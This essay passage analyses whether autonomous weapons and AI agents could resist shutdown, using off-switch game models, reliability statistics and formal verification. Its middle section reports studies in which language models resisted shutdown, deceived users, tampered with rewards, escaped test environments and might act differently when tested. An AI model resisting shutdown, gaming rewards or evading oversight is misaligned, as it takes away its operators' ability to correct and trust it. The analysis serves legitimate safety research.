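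Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that concluding a system will resist shutdown requires extra premises about what its goals are and how it weighs them. A system may have several goals, and one of them might be to respect what people want, which could outweigh the benefit of staying on. Thorstad's main target is the claim that AI could cause unstoppable human extinction, but the objection also applies to weapons. It is less reassuring for a weapon that pursues only a single narrow score, because the weapon has no other goal that could outweigh staying on. However, a loitering munition achieves its goal by blowing itself up, so survival is useful to it only for the few minutes before impact.

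Thorstad also examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can try to prevent someone from pressing its shutdown button, leave the button alone, or press it. Under six assumptions, the agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has tampered with the button.

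Thorstad's reply starts with the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog would normally rather eat it, but being asked changes its preference. If designers could build a machine like that, an order to stop would change which action it scored highest, and it would have nothing to gain by blocking the order.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes one way an order could have this effect. In its model, a robot is considering an action worth some amount $U$ to a human, but is uncertain what $U$ is. It can bypass the human and act, which yields $U$, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also defer by proposing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The robot's payoff is whatever the human gets.

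Suppose the action is an attack on a vehicle. With probability 0.6 the vehicle is hostile and the attack is worth +10, and with probability 0.4 it is friendly and the attack is worth −20. A fully informed human will allow the first attack and stop the second. The expected values are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{act:}\quad & 0.6(10) + 0.4(-20) = -2\\
\text{switch off:}\quad & 0\\
\text{defer:}\quad & 0.6(10) + 0.4(0) = 6
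\end{aligned}$$

Deferring to the human beats the next best option by 6. The robot gains from leaving the off switch alone because the human's decision carries information about $U$ that the robot lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

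If the robot is certain that the vehicle is hostile, acting and deferring are both worth 10, so it has no incentive to defer. If the operator wrongly stops even 5 per cent of good attacks, deferring is worth only 9.5, and the robot does better by bypassing the operator. Hamilton's drone is in this position because it had a fixed score for destroying missile sites and no uncertainty about whether a site should be destroyed. It therefore learned nothing about its goal from a no-go and only lost points.

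Human error weakens the incentive even when the robot is uncertain. Go back to the first example, and let the operator make the wrong decision with probability $e$, whichever kind of vehicle it is. Deferring is then worth

$$0.6(1-e)(10) + 0.4e(-20) = 6 - 14e$$

This falls to 4.6 if the operator errs 10 per cent of the time, and to zero at about 43 per cent. Above that rate, the robot does best by switching itself off, because attacking without permission is still worth −2. An unreliable operator therefore doesn't always give a robot a reason to rebel.

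The result changes if the robot starts out more confident that the vehicle is hostile. At 90 per cent confidence, acting is worth 7 and deferring is worth $9 - 11e$, so the robot does better by ignoring any operator who errs more than about 18 per cent of the time. Exhausted operators watching a poor video feed could plausibly err that often.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a gentler model of error, in which people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the incentive to defer is

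$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$, $\pi'$ is how steeply that probability rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty increases the first term. The second term is the robot's expected loss if the human overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reaches the same conclusion about a robot that is too certain and faces an irrational human.

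A robot sometimes should not defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. Soldiers have better judgement than a toddler, but an air-defence system built on the same reasoning might still give little weight to a crew that had made several bad decisions. The system would then override people for their own good, which few armies would knowingly accept.

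Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful, and that the loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. The game also assumes that waiting does no harm. In the 90 per cent example, deferring to a perfect operator is worth 9 points and acting is worth 7, so acting becomes the better choice if the delay loses more than 2 points. In combat, the harm from a delay can easily exceed the value of the attack.

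A drone may also see things that its operator cannot. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied cases where each side has only part of the information. In their example, a human wants to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI assistant knows whether the deletion code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely. Running old code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while running new code is worth −5 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0.

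If the assistant always waits, the human's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new. Under the best policy, the assistant therefore acts without asking a perfectly rational human half the time, even though both want the same thing.

In the equivalent case for a drone, the drone might have a close view of the target while the operator has a map of friendly positions. Garber and colleagues show that giving the operator more information can sometimes make the machine defer less. They also show that a machine that observes everything the human observes has no need to defer at all. This would worry a commander who could see the battle only through the drone's camera.

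This analysis concerns a robot whose payoff is the same as the human's. The game gives designers a good reason to avoid fixed scores and false certainty, but it cannot show that a particular weapon has the payoff they intended. None of these models includes the option of attacking the person who holds the off switch, which is far more extreme than bypassing the switch.

### What AI models have done when told to stop

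Experiments on general-purpose models give some evidence about how real systems behave. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that might help an AI system escape human control. These properties include self-preservation, strategic deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a score). Three of the reviewers independently judged whether each study measured what it intended to, how fully it covered the property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment.

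They rated the overall case for loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence, not an estimate of probability. No study earned the top grade for showing that a property was present, and none scored well on whether its findings would hold in real use. The only study to earn a top grade found that models lacked situational awareness, the ability to use knowledge about themselves and their circumstances.

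Uuk and colleagues found only two suitable studies of self-preservation. Both reported the behaviour, but both results had other possible explanations. In one study, 16 major models were placed in fictional crises and acted to preserve themselves. But a harmful act was the only way to keep pursuing the assigned goal, so the scenario may have tested problem-solving more than self-preservation. In the other study, the behaviour became much rarer when the researchers removed explicit information about the threat to the model's values. The reviewers could not rule out that the models were playing a role suggested by the scenario. They note that a stricter judge might downgrade this evidence to "speculative".

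The evidence on reward hacking is closer to Hamilton's story. In one of the studies, researchers trained language models on a series of tasks with scores that were increasingly easy to exploit. In fewer than one in a hundred later attempts, the models tampered with the reward itself, which nobody had trained them to do. Further training against such behaviour did not eliminate it. This supports the premise that training may fail to rule out every harmful act, though the researchers had deliberately set up conditions in which bad habits could develop.

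Uuk and colleagues chose studies for the review partly for their influence, which probably favours striking results. The lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, so the modest verdict is unlikely to reflect a wish to play down the danger. The review's main weakness is that it covers systems available up to mid-2025, and much more capable models have come out since. Uuk and colleagues describe their findings as a baseline for monitoring, not an upper limit on the risk.

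In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether models resist shutdown. They gave 13 models a list of maths problems and announced partway through that a shutdown was coming. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. An explicit request to allow the shutdown cut this to 2 per cent or less in two of them, but only to 72 per cent in the third. Resistance depended heavily on the wording and placement of the request. In the least favourable arrangement, Schlatter and colleagues found resistance of up to 97 per cent despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown.

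Thorstad cautions against drawing strong conclusions from this experiment because it involved one kind of task and no serious harm, and because most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from a single model. Researchers at Google DeepMind also found that giving even clearer instructions, or explaining the reason for the shutdown, ended the resistance in three leading models. According to BlueDot's summary of the dispute, they attributed the resistance to ambiguous instructions, while others had suspected self-preservation.

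Thorstad and the DeepMind researchers are probably right about the cause in most of these trials, but that should only partly reassure an operator. Orders in combat are often hurried or garbled, and a soldier who presses a stop button should not have to word the request carefully or give reasons. A machine that keeps going because it misread an order is still out of control in Scharre's sense.

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* tested a language model that controlled a robot dog on patrol. A person could press a button to shut the dog down. When the model detected the button press, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this less common but did not eliminate it in simulated trials. The dog was unarmed and the model did not attack anyone, but this is the closest of the experiments to a military robot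 because the model controlled a physical machine.

A model that directs other machines might also disobey orders to act against them. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a study in which chatbots defied orders and deceived users when asked to delete another model. An officer who told such a model to shut down one of its drones would therefore want confirmation from the drone as well as from the model.

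More recent incidents happened while models were working on assigned tasks. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the developers had switched off their cyber-misuse filters. It found no resulting harm and stopped the runs within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers. In October Anthropic described cases in which its Claude models had exceeded their instructions, several during ordinary use, and said the real-world impact was minimal.

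These incidents should not be applied directly to armed drones. Rebecca Gordon (2026) does this in *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones*. She describes two OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems, asks readers to imagine armed agents escaping the limits armies put on them, and then says this is already happening in Ukraine. Her example is the Zaporizhzhia drone, but nothing suggests that its target-recognition software had escaped any limit its operators set. The agents and the drone are both called AI, but they share very little else that bears on whether one would turn on its controllers.

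The rates from these experiments do not carry over to weapons either. One model resisted shutdown in 72 per cent of trials with maths problems, but the rate changed so much with the wording of a single request that it cannot tell us how often a drone would resist, even one running the same model. Uuk and colleagues warn that findings from text may transfer poorly to other kinds of system, where the same property could look different. For example, a chatbot deceives by making false statements, whereas a planning system might leave a sighting out of its report. A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested.

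Unlike a tank classifier, however, these systems can meet the premises about goals and obstacles. An army that puts a general-purpose model in charge of weapons would therefore be relying mostly on the limits it places on what the model can do. A failure also may not look like Hamilton's story. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical case in military logistics in which an operator withdraws an AI system's authority to redirect shipments after finding bad data. The main screen shows the order as acknowledged, but a second software agent, to which the system had delegated part of the work, keeps issuing changes through a separate service. If the system were assigning targets, the attacks would continue even though the operator's screen showed that they had stopped.

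## What testing can and cannot rule out

An army could test whether a weapon would attack its own side by running it thousands of times and counting such attacks. If there were none, officials could truthfully say that nobody had ever seen it happen. They would probably also like to say that it was very unlikely, or even impossible.

If a failure never occurs in trials, engineers can say that it has not been observed. They can also say that it is very unlikely on future missions, if there were enough trials and they resembled those missions. But no number of clean trials can show that the failure is impossible on every mission the weapon could ever fly, because a failure with a probability of one in a billion would almost certainly not have shown up either. To show that something is impossible, engineers need an argument about how the weapon works. For example, they can tell without a test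 flight that a drone with a range of 20 kilometres cannot hit a headquarters 50 kilometres from its launch point.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a weapon attacks its own side with probability $p$ on each mission, and that the missions are independent of one another. The chance of $n$ missions in a row without such an attack is $(1-p)^n$. Testers want to know how large $p$ could be before a clean record would be surprising, and by convention they call a result surprising if it had less than a 5 per cent chance. Setting the chance equal to 5 per cent gives

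$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The true rate could be anywhere below that bound, including zero.

A test programme of 3,000 missions would be long for most weapons, but even if no robot attacked its own side, the failure rate could still be one in 1,000. If an army then bought 2,000 of these robots and flew each one 50 times, that rate would mean about 100 attacks on its own side in 100,000 missions. To support a rate of one in a million, the army would need about 3 million test missions without such an attack. Even at that rate, the fleet would have nearly a 10 per cent chance of at least one attack over its 100,000 missions.

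A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about one in 630. The engineers would presumably fix the cause, but the repaired software would, strictly speaking, be a different program that has not yet flown any missions.

The Patriot missile system's shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 show how much testing it can take to demonstrate a very low error rate. To keep friendly aircraft below 1 per cent of its targets in that campaign, the Patriot would have needed to shoot down fewer than about one in 450,000 friendly sorties. Demonstrating that rate in trials would take about 1.35 million friendly sorties without a shootdown, equivalent to 33 campaigns of the same size.

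The trials also have to give the weapon a chance to fail. In its September 2026 trials, Ukraine's defence ministry required drones to hit a moving vehicle, which tested whether they could hit a target they had locked on to. A trial like that provides no evidence about friendly fire unless friendly vehicles are also on the range.

### Butler and Finelli's argument

Aviation engineers have much stricter targets than one in a million. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli asked whether testing could ever show that software met them. They took a typical requirement for flight-control software, a failure probability of one in a billion over a 10-hour mission. Software that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million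 years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

One possible way around the problem is to fix bugs as they are found and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to 0.08 per cent as programmers removed bugs. If that trend had continued, the program would have met the aviation target after 23 fixes. But the 23rd bug would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years at 10 inputs a second.

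Alternatively, separate teams can each write a version of the program, and the system can use the answer that most versions give. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make similar mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than they would have if the versions had failed independently. Testing can't establish that failures are independent, since versions that fail together once in 10 million hours would probably run for a century without doing so. An army that added a second target classifier as a check would have the same problem. If both classifiers had learned from the same pictures of tanks, both might mistake the same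 friendly vehicle for an enemy.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely and are quick to test. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough on their figures. A circuit that only authorises a launch might qualify, but a drone's target-recognition software would not. Scaleout's software processes 30 images a second, or 18,000 in a 10-minute flight. To keep the chance of a wrong identification below one in a million per flight, the software would have to be wrong on fewer than about one image in 18 billion. Testers also can't count each image as a separate trial, because consecutive images are nearly identical.

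Other specialists reached similar conclusions. Littlewood wrote in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically justify claiming are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

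The argument still holds up because it is mostly arithmetic. But a program could be far more reliable than testers can demonstrate, and armies may not need airliner standards. Butler and Finelli thought the alternatives were to relax the requirement or give up on measuring reliability by experiment, and they liked neither. Relaxing the requirement seems reasonable for a cheap drone that flies towards enemy-held ground, but much harder to accept for the armed jets that the US Air Force wants to fly beside its crewed fighters. If 150 of these jets each flew 100 missions a year, and one mission in 1,000 ended in an attack on their own side, there would be 15 such attacks every year.

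### Too many combinations

The rule of three assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the missions to come. Drawing a fair sample is difficult because so many conditions can affect a weapon. With 100 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is raining or whether the sun is behind the target, there are

$$2^{100} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{30}$$

combinations. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 40 trillion years. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives a lower but still unmanageable figure. It lists weather, terrain, bystanders, enemy actions and friendly forces among the things that vary, and estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations.

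Ten well-chosen tests can cover every pairing of 100 yes-or-no conditions, so a careful team can find most failures that depend on only one or two of them. Failures that need several conditions at once are much easier to miss. The loss of the British Tornado, for example, involved a steep descent, a dead identification system, missing communications equipment and a crew trained to shoot quickly.

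Software errors add more possibilities for failure. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, though very rigorous testing has cut the rate to between 0.1 and 0.5 in some cases. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even the lowest of these rates would leave about 2,000 errors. NASA reduced the known errors in the space shuttle's code to zero, but that code had only about 500,000 lines and took teams of engineers a huge amount of work.

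When F-22 fighters crossed the international date line, their computers shut down. Sampling can miss a fault like this because it appeared only at the crossing, so no number of flight hours elsewhere could have revealed it. Scharre calls the result nearly a catastrophic loss of the aircraft.

All eight F-22s also failed together, which violates the assumption that trials are independent. Identical weapons run identical software, so a condition that makes one fail may make all of them fail. Suppose that 2,000 robots each fly one mission a day for 50 days. If each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of failing on each mission, the army will see about two failures a day and will probably ground the fleet within a week. If instead some shared condition makes every robot fail on one day in 1,000, the expected number of failures over the 50 days is the same, 100. But the army then has a 95 per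 cent chance of seeing no failures and a 5 per cent chance of losing control of all 2,000 robots at once.

Shared failures also make the test record weaker than it looks. If the army had produced its 3,000 clean missions by flying 100 drones a day for 30 days, it would have sampled only 30 days. By the rule of three, a shared failure could still occur as often as about one day in 10. Scharre points out that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once, and he considers mass fratricide a distinctive risk of autonomous weapons.

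### Heat, new missions and the enemy

A test range never fully reproduces battlefield conditions. Minval Politika, an Azerbaijani outlet, summarised a Wall Street Journal report on a US Army exercise in the Mojave Desert in July 2026. In temperatures near 43 °C, servers overheated and batteries ran down and would not recharge. Soldiers wrapped antennas in T-shirts soaked in iced water. Strong winds carried drones behind rocky peaks, where they lost their radio links. These were mostly hardware problems, which exercises are meant to find. But American forces have fought in deserts for decades, so the heat is unlikely to have surprised them.

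Soldiers also use weapons in ways that nobody tested. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed to hit buildings and other fixed targets, which aircrews later learned to use against moving vehicles. The crews noticed what worked and adjusted, but an autonomous weapon sent on a new kind of mission has to rely on the software it already has.

Enemies pose a worse problem because they can look for failures, whereas the rule of three treats dangerous conditions as chance events. For example, a certain pattern of paint might make a classifier mistake a friendly truck for a launcher. If that pattern never occurs naturally, the measured failure rate could be close to zero, but an enemy who discovers it could make it occur every day. Slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, warn that small and sometimes undetectable changes in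 an AI system's inputs can alter its outputs.

Testers can search for such weaknesses too, and they have advantages, such as access to the code and being able to run it as often as they like. But they have to find and fix every serious weakness before the enemy finds one, and the enemy can keep searching for as long as the weapon is in service.

### Software that changes after approval

Test results apply to the software version that the testers ran. Suppose a drone maker releases new software every two weeks and flies 500 test missions with each version, all without a failure. If the latest version is treated as a new program, only its own 500 missions count, and they are good evidence only for a failure rate below one in 167. The year's 13,000 missions would be good evidence for a rate below one in 4,000 only if all the versions could be treated as the same program.

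Repeating every test after each small change would be wasteful, since a new map colour is unlikely to affect target selection. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes attaching each piece of test evidence to one configuration, with an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. A change would then invalidate only the evidence that depended on the changed part. The scheme is sensible, but Srivastava has not tried it out. It also depends on engineers knowing which parts affect which others, and they can miss connections, as the F-22's designers did when they failed to foresee that a longitude could shut down the aircraft's computers.

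Some software can also continue learning in the field, which would make the problem permanent. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, with unknown effects on its next mission over brown ground. The guidebook warns that test results for such a system describe it only at the time of the test, and that it may gradually lose its original training, especially for rare but important situations. Encountering a friendly vehicle in an unexpected place is one such situation.

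An enemy could exploit this learning too. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* notes that camouflage, deception and electronic warfare could distort the data from which a weapon learns. It acknowledges that the autonomous attacks reported in Ukraine did not involve weapons adapting to battlefield data. Armies can avoid this risk for now by freezing the software before each mission and testing every update, but they would then adapt more slowly than the enemy.

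### Weapons that can recognise a test

A weapon that attacked its own side on half of its real missions but never during a test would pass 3,000 trials as surely as a perfect weapon would. A pass would therefore give the army no reason to think it had the perfect weapon rather than the flawed one, and more trials of the same kind would not help.

Even unintelligent software can behave differently in tests than in use. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run cleanly only during them, as US regulators revealed in 2015. A dishonest supplier or a saboteur could do the same with a weapon. A simple classifier could also behave differently by accident, if the test range had snow on the ground and the front line did not.

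General-purpose models pose a harder problem because they might work out from context that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Uuk and colleagues' review contains evidence that models lacked this kind of awareness, but that evidence predates the current models.

Testers can respond by making tests look like missions. They can feed the software recordings from real flights, or hold unannounced drills in which the crew doesn't know that the warheads are inert. But recordings cannot show how the world would have reacted to the weapon's choices, and no army will put its own soldiers in front of a live weapon to test it. Tests of the most dangerous situations are therefore the hardest to disguise. Examining the software's internal workings could provide evidence that doesn't depend on disguising the test, though large neural networks are hard to interpret.

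### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. His theory of "normal accidents" is about systems whose parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and are so tightly coupled that trouble spreads from one part to the next before anyone can step in.

Perrow's main example, which Scharre retells, is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. A pressure valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes for the open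 one. Testing each part separately would not have revealed how they would interact.

The claim that such accidents are inevitable over a long enough period is weaker than it sounds, since anything with a fixed chance of happening will eventually happen. A general need not worry about an accident expected once in a million years. Perrow's more important claims are that nobody can reliably estimate the rate in advance, and that extra safety devices can cause accidents of their own by making the system more complicated.

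Researchers who study high-reliability organisations replied that some people run very dangerous systems with remarkably few accidents. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. They credited constant training, overlapping checks and a willingness to report mistakes. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard can stop a landing. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of near misses and thought they fitted Perrow's theory better, partly because secrecy and fear of blame had prevented people from learning from them. The high-reliability researchers could fairly count it in their favour that no American nuclear weapon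 had detonated by accident.

How well Perrow's theory of accidents in tightly coupled systems applies to a weapon depends on the weapon's design. A single-use drone with one warhead is not very tightly coupled to other systems, and its failure usually ends with one explosion. The theory fits networks better. In Central Command's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, two Patriot batteries and a command centre reinforced one another's mistake until someone ordered a launch. Drones in a swarm that share target data could reinforce one another's mistakes much faster. Some slack, such as a delay before one drone can act on another's report, makes these networks safer.

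The high-reliability studies give much more reason for hope about a weapon like the Phalanx, which the same crew can operate and practise with for years, than about a drone that nobody can watch. The organisations in those studies were reliable because people noticed problems and stopped operations. Good habits also decay, as the rushed training aboard the USS Gettysburg showed, and neither side of the debate promises zero accidents.

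### The best case for testing

Testing is most useful for finding failures, which is much easier than showing that none remain. If a team discovers in a simulator that its drone attacks ambulances, the team has learned something valuable, even if it cannot calculate the drone's final failure rate.

Simulation also makes it practical to run very large numbers of trials. If a computer runs a 10-minute mission 1,000 times faster than real time, 3 million missions take about 21 days, and 1,000 computers can finish them in half an hour. The Department of Defense guidebook describes simulations covering trillions of scenarios. It also warns that methods that cover so many circumstances rely on simplifications that make them less accurate, while the most realistic tests are slow and expensive.

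The cost of those simplifications can be put in a formula. Let $p_{\text{sim}}$ be the failure rate in simulation, and let $q$ be the share of real missions on which the simulator would wrongly predict that the weapon would behave. Then

$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{sim}} + q$$

Simulation can make the bound on $p_{\text{sim}}$ tiny, but only real flights can limit $q$. If 300 real flights all match the simulator's predictions, $q$ could still be as high as one in 100, and more simulations would not lower that figure. The guidebook therefore recommends that testers alternate between the two, using large simulations to find the conditions where the weapon's performance is in doubt, checking those conditions with realistic trials, and correcting the simulator whenever the results disagree.

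Armies can collect much more real evidence by testing target-selection software in flight before connecting it to a warhead. A piloted drone can carry the software while it records what it would have attacked, and analysts can compare its choices with what was really there. An army that flew 3,000 such drones a day would pass 3 million trials in less than three years, in real weather and under real jamming. It could also run each new version of the software on the old recordings. These trials would not be fully independent, and somebody would have to establish what was in every picture, but this seems the most promising way to support a claim like one in a million.

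The next stage is to field a few armed robots where a failure could do little damage, and expand their use if they do well. The Pentagon's Project Agincourt, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up in September 2026 to speed up the adoption of robotic weapons, partly follows this approach. Its leaders wrote in a letter that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems grow, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat is as realistic as a trial can be, but it provides useful evidence about safety only if someone records the failures, and nobody was watching when Aero Center's drones hunted for targets near Bakhmut. If commanders judge systems mainly by the enemies they destroy, a drone that also endangers friendly troops could score very well.

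Advocates of autonomy can reasonably ask why a machine should have to be perfect when soldiers are not. If soldiers attack friends on one mission in 1,000, a robot that completes 3,000 missions without doing so is probably no worse. The fewer such mistakes people make, the more clean missions a robot needs to match them. Patriots, with their human crews, shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties in 2003, so a replacement would need about 60,000 clean encounters to show that it was no worse. Armies would also need good records of human mistakes under comparable conditions. Even a robot that matched soldiers on average could be more dangerous if all its failures came on the same day.

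### How the Pentagon tests AI-enabled weapons

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires testers to keep a set of test data hidden from developers, who could otherwise tune the software to pass. The data must include situations unlike those in training, and may include false or erroneous inputs. Testers must also try to deceive the system and to corrupt the data it learns from. After fielding, programmes need a plan for spotting changes in the weapon or its surroundings that require new tests.

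The 2025 guidebook describes the stages in more detail. Testers start with single components, such as a camera and its recognition software, then test larger assemblies and finally the whole weapon. They begin in simulation, then use the weapon's actual computer, then real vehicles facing simulated threats, before moving to closed ranges and finally to realistic exercises with troops. The guidebook says that no single method provides enough evidence, and it does not claim that all of them together are "sufficient to guarantee success". It recommends adding mathematical analysis and an onboard monitor that can block unsafe actions.

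However, the manual focuses on supervised learning, the method engineers use to train image classifiers, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. Reinforcement learning is used to train drones by trial and error, and generative AI includes general-purpose language models. These are the systems most likely to treat an operator as an obstacle. The Pentagon's most developed test rules therefore cover mistaken identity much better than they cover cases like Colonel Hamilton's drone.

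Practice also falls short of the written rules. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that Pentagon-wide test policies were not fully consistent with leading practices such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development. In October 2026 it reported on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on six of the projects had identified risks in operational use. That is partly good news, since reviews are meant to find risks, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But three of the 10 officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The Pentagon's independent test office has also had fewer people to check such things since Hegseth cut its authorised civilian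 posts from 126 to 30 in 2025, though Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that staffing recovered to 45. Without monitoring to count failures, an army could fly hundreds of thousands of missions and still not know how often its weapons fail.

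## What mathematical proof and built-in limits can guarantee

Formal verification is the most rigorous argument about how a weapon works. It is a mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a written specification under stated assumptions. Engineers first write the model, which lists every state the system can be in and every event that can change its state. They then specify a property the system should always have and prove that no sequence of events, however long, can violate it. Finally, they list the assumptions that must hold for the real machine to behave like the model.

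Suppose an army wants a proof that a robot's gun never fires at a friendly soldier.

### From "friendly soldier" to "firing circuit"

The engineers have trouble writing the property down because they must define "friendly soldier" in terms of the data in the robot's computer, which are only pixels, radio signals and other sensor readings. No known formula picks out exactly the images that show a friendly soldier, and an enemy in a captured uniform could produce the same image. The engineers could prove that the gun never fires when the classifier's output is "friend", but this would be true even if the classifier labelled every friend an enemy.

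They can prove something close to what the army wants, which is that the firing circuit stays open, so that no current reaches the gun, unless a valid authorisation has arrived. Let $a$ be 1 when the controller holds a valid authorisation and 0 when it does not, and let $c$ be 1 when the firing circuit is closed and 0 when it is open. The property is then $c \le a$. In a simple model, four events can happen:

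- An authorisation arrives, and $a$ becomes 1.
- The targeting software requests a shot, and $c$ becomes 1 if $a$ is 1.
- The shot ends, and both become 0.
- The authorisation expires, and $a$ becomes 0.

Both values start at 0, so the property is true at the start. The engineers then check whether any event could make it false, and only the fourth can. If the authorisation expires while the circuit is closed, $a$ drops to 0 and $c$ stays at 1, so the gun keeps firing without permission. Testers could easily miss this, because it happens only if the authorisation expires during a burst of fire. Once the engineers change the design so that expiry also opens the circuit, no event can make the property false, so it stays true after any number of events in any order.

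The proof shows more than any number of trials without a failure could. It holds whatever the targeting software does, because in the model the software can request a shot at any moment, so the engineers do not have to understand the neural network.

Engineers still have to make sure that the real controller matches the model. The program on the chip has to do what the model describes, the switch must not weld shut, and no other wire may feed the gun. An authorisation is "valid" only in the sense that it carries the right cryptographic key, so an enemy who steals the key can send valid authorisations. A proof about software would not have prevented the deaths at Lohatla if the investigators were right to blame a mechanical failure. And if a person authorises a shot at a friendly soldier by mistake, the gun can fire and still meet the requirement for valid authorisation.

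### Rice's theorem

In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which either all programs have or none do.

No program can always tell whether a weapon's software would ever fire without authorisation. If such a checker existed, a saboteur could write software that runs the checker on its own code, fires without authorisation if the answer is "safe", and never fires if the answer is "unsafe". The checker would be wrong about this software either way. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses much the same argument to show that no program can check whether an arbitrary AI system will always behave acceptably.

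Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) applied the idea to war in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. In their example, an army drone lands on a suspicious self-driving vehicle, reads the autopilot's code and must destroy the vehicle only if the code is malicious. They proved that no program could get every such case right, even if all the code was certain to finish quickly. They acknowledged that the cases it got wrong might be rare and artificial.

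Checking every state a weapon's computer could be in is impractical, though possible in principle because real computers have finite memory. A single megabit of memory has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible states.

The theorem is a good reason to distrust a supplier who claims that its tool can verify any software. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) suggests teaching students to read marketing claims this way. But engineers can still prove things about a particular program. The firing controller has so few states and events that anyone can check it by hand. Melo and colleagues point out that engineers can also build an unlimited number of safe systems by combining parts already proved safe in ways that preserve safety.

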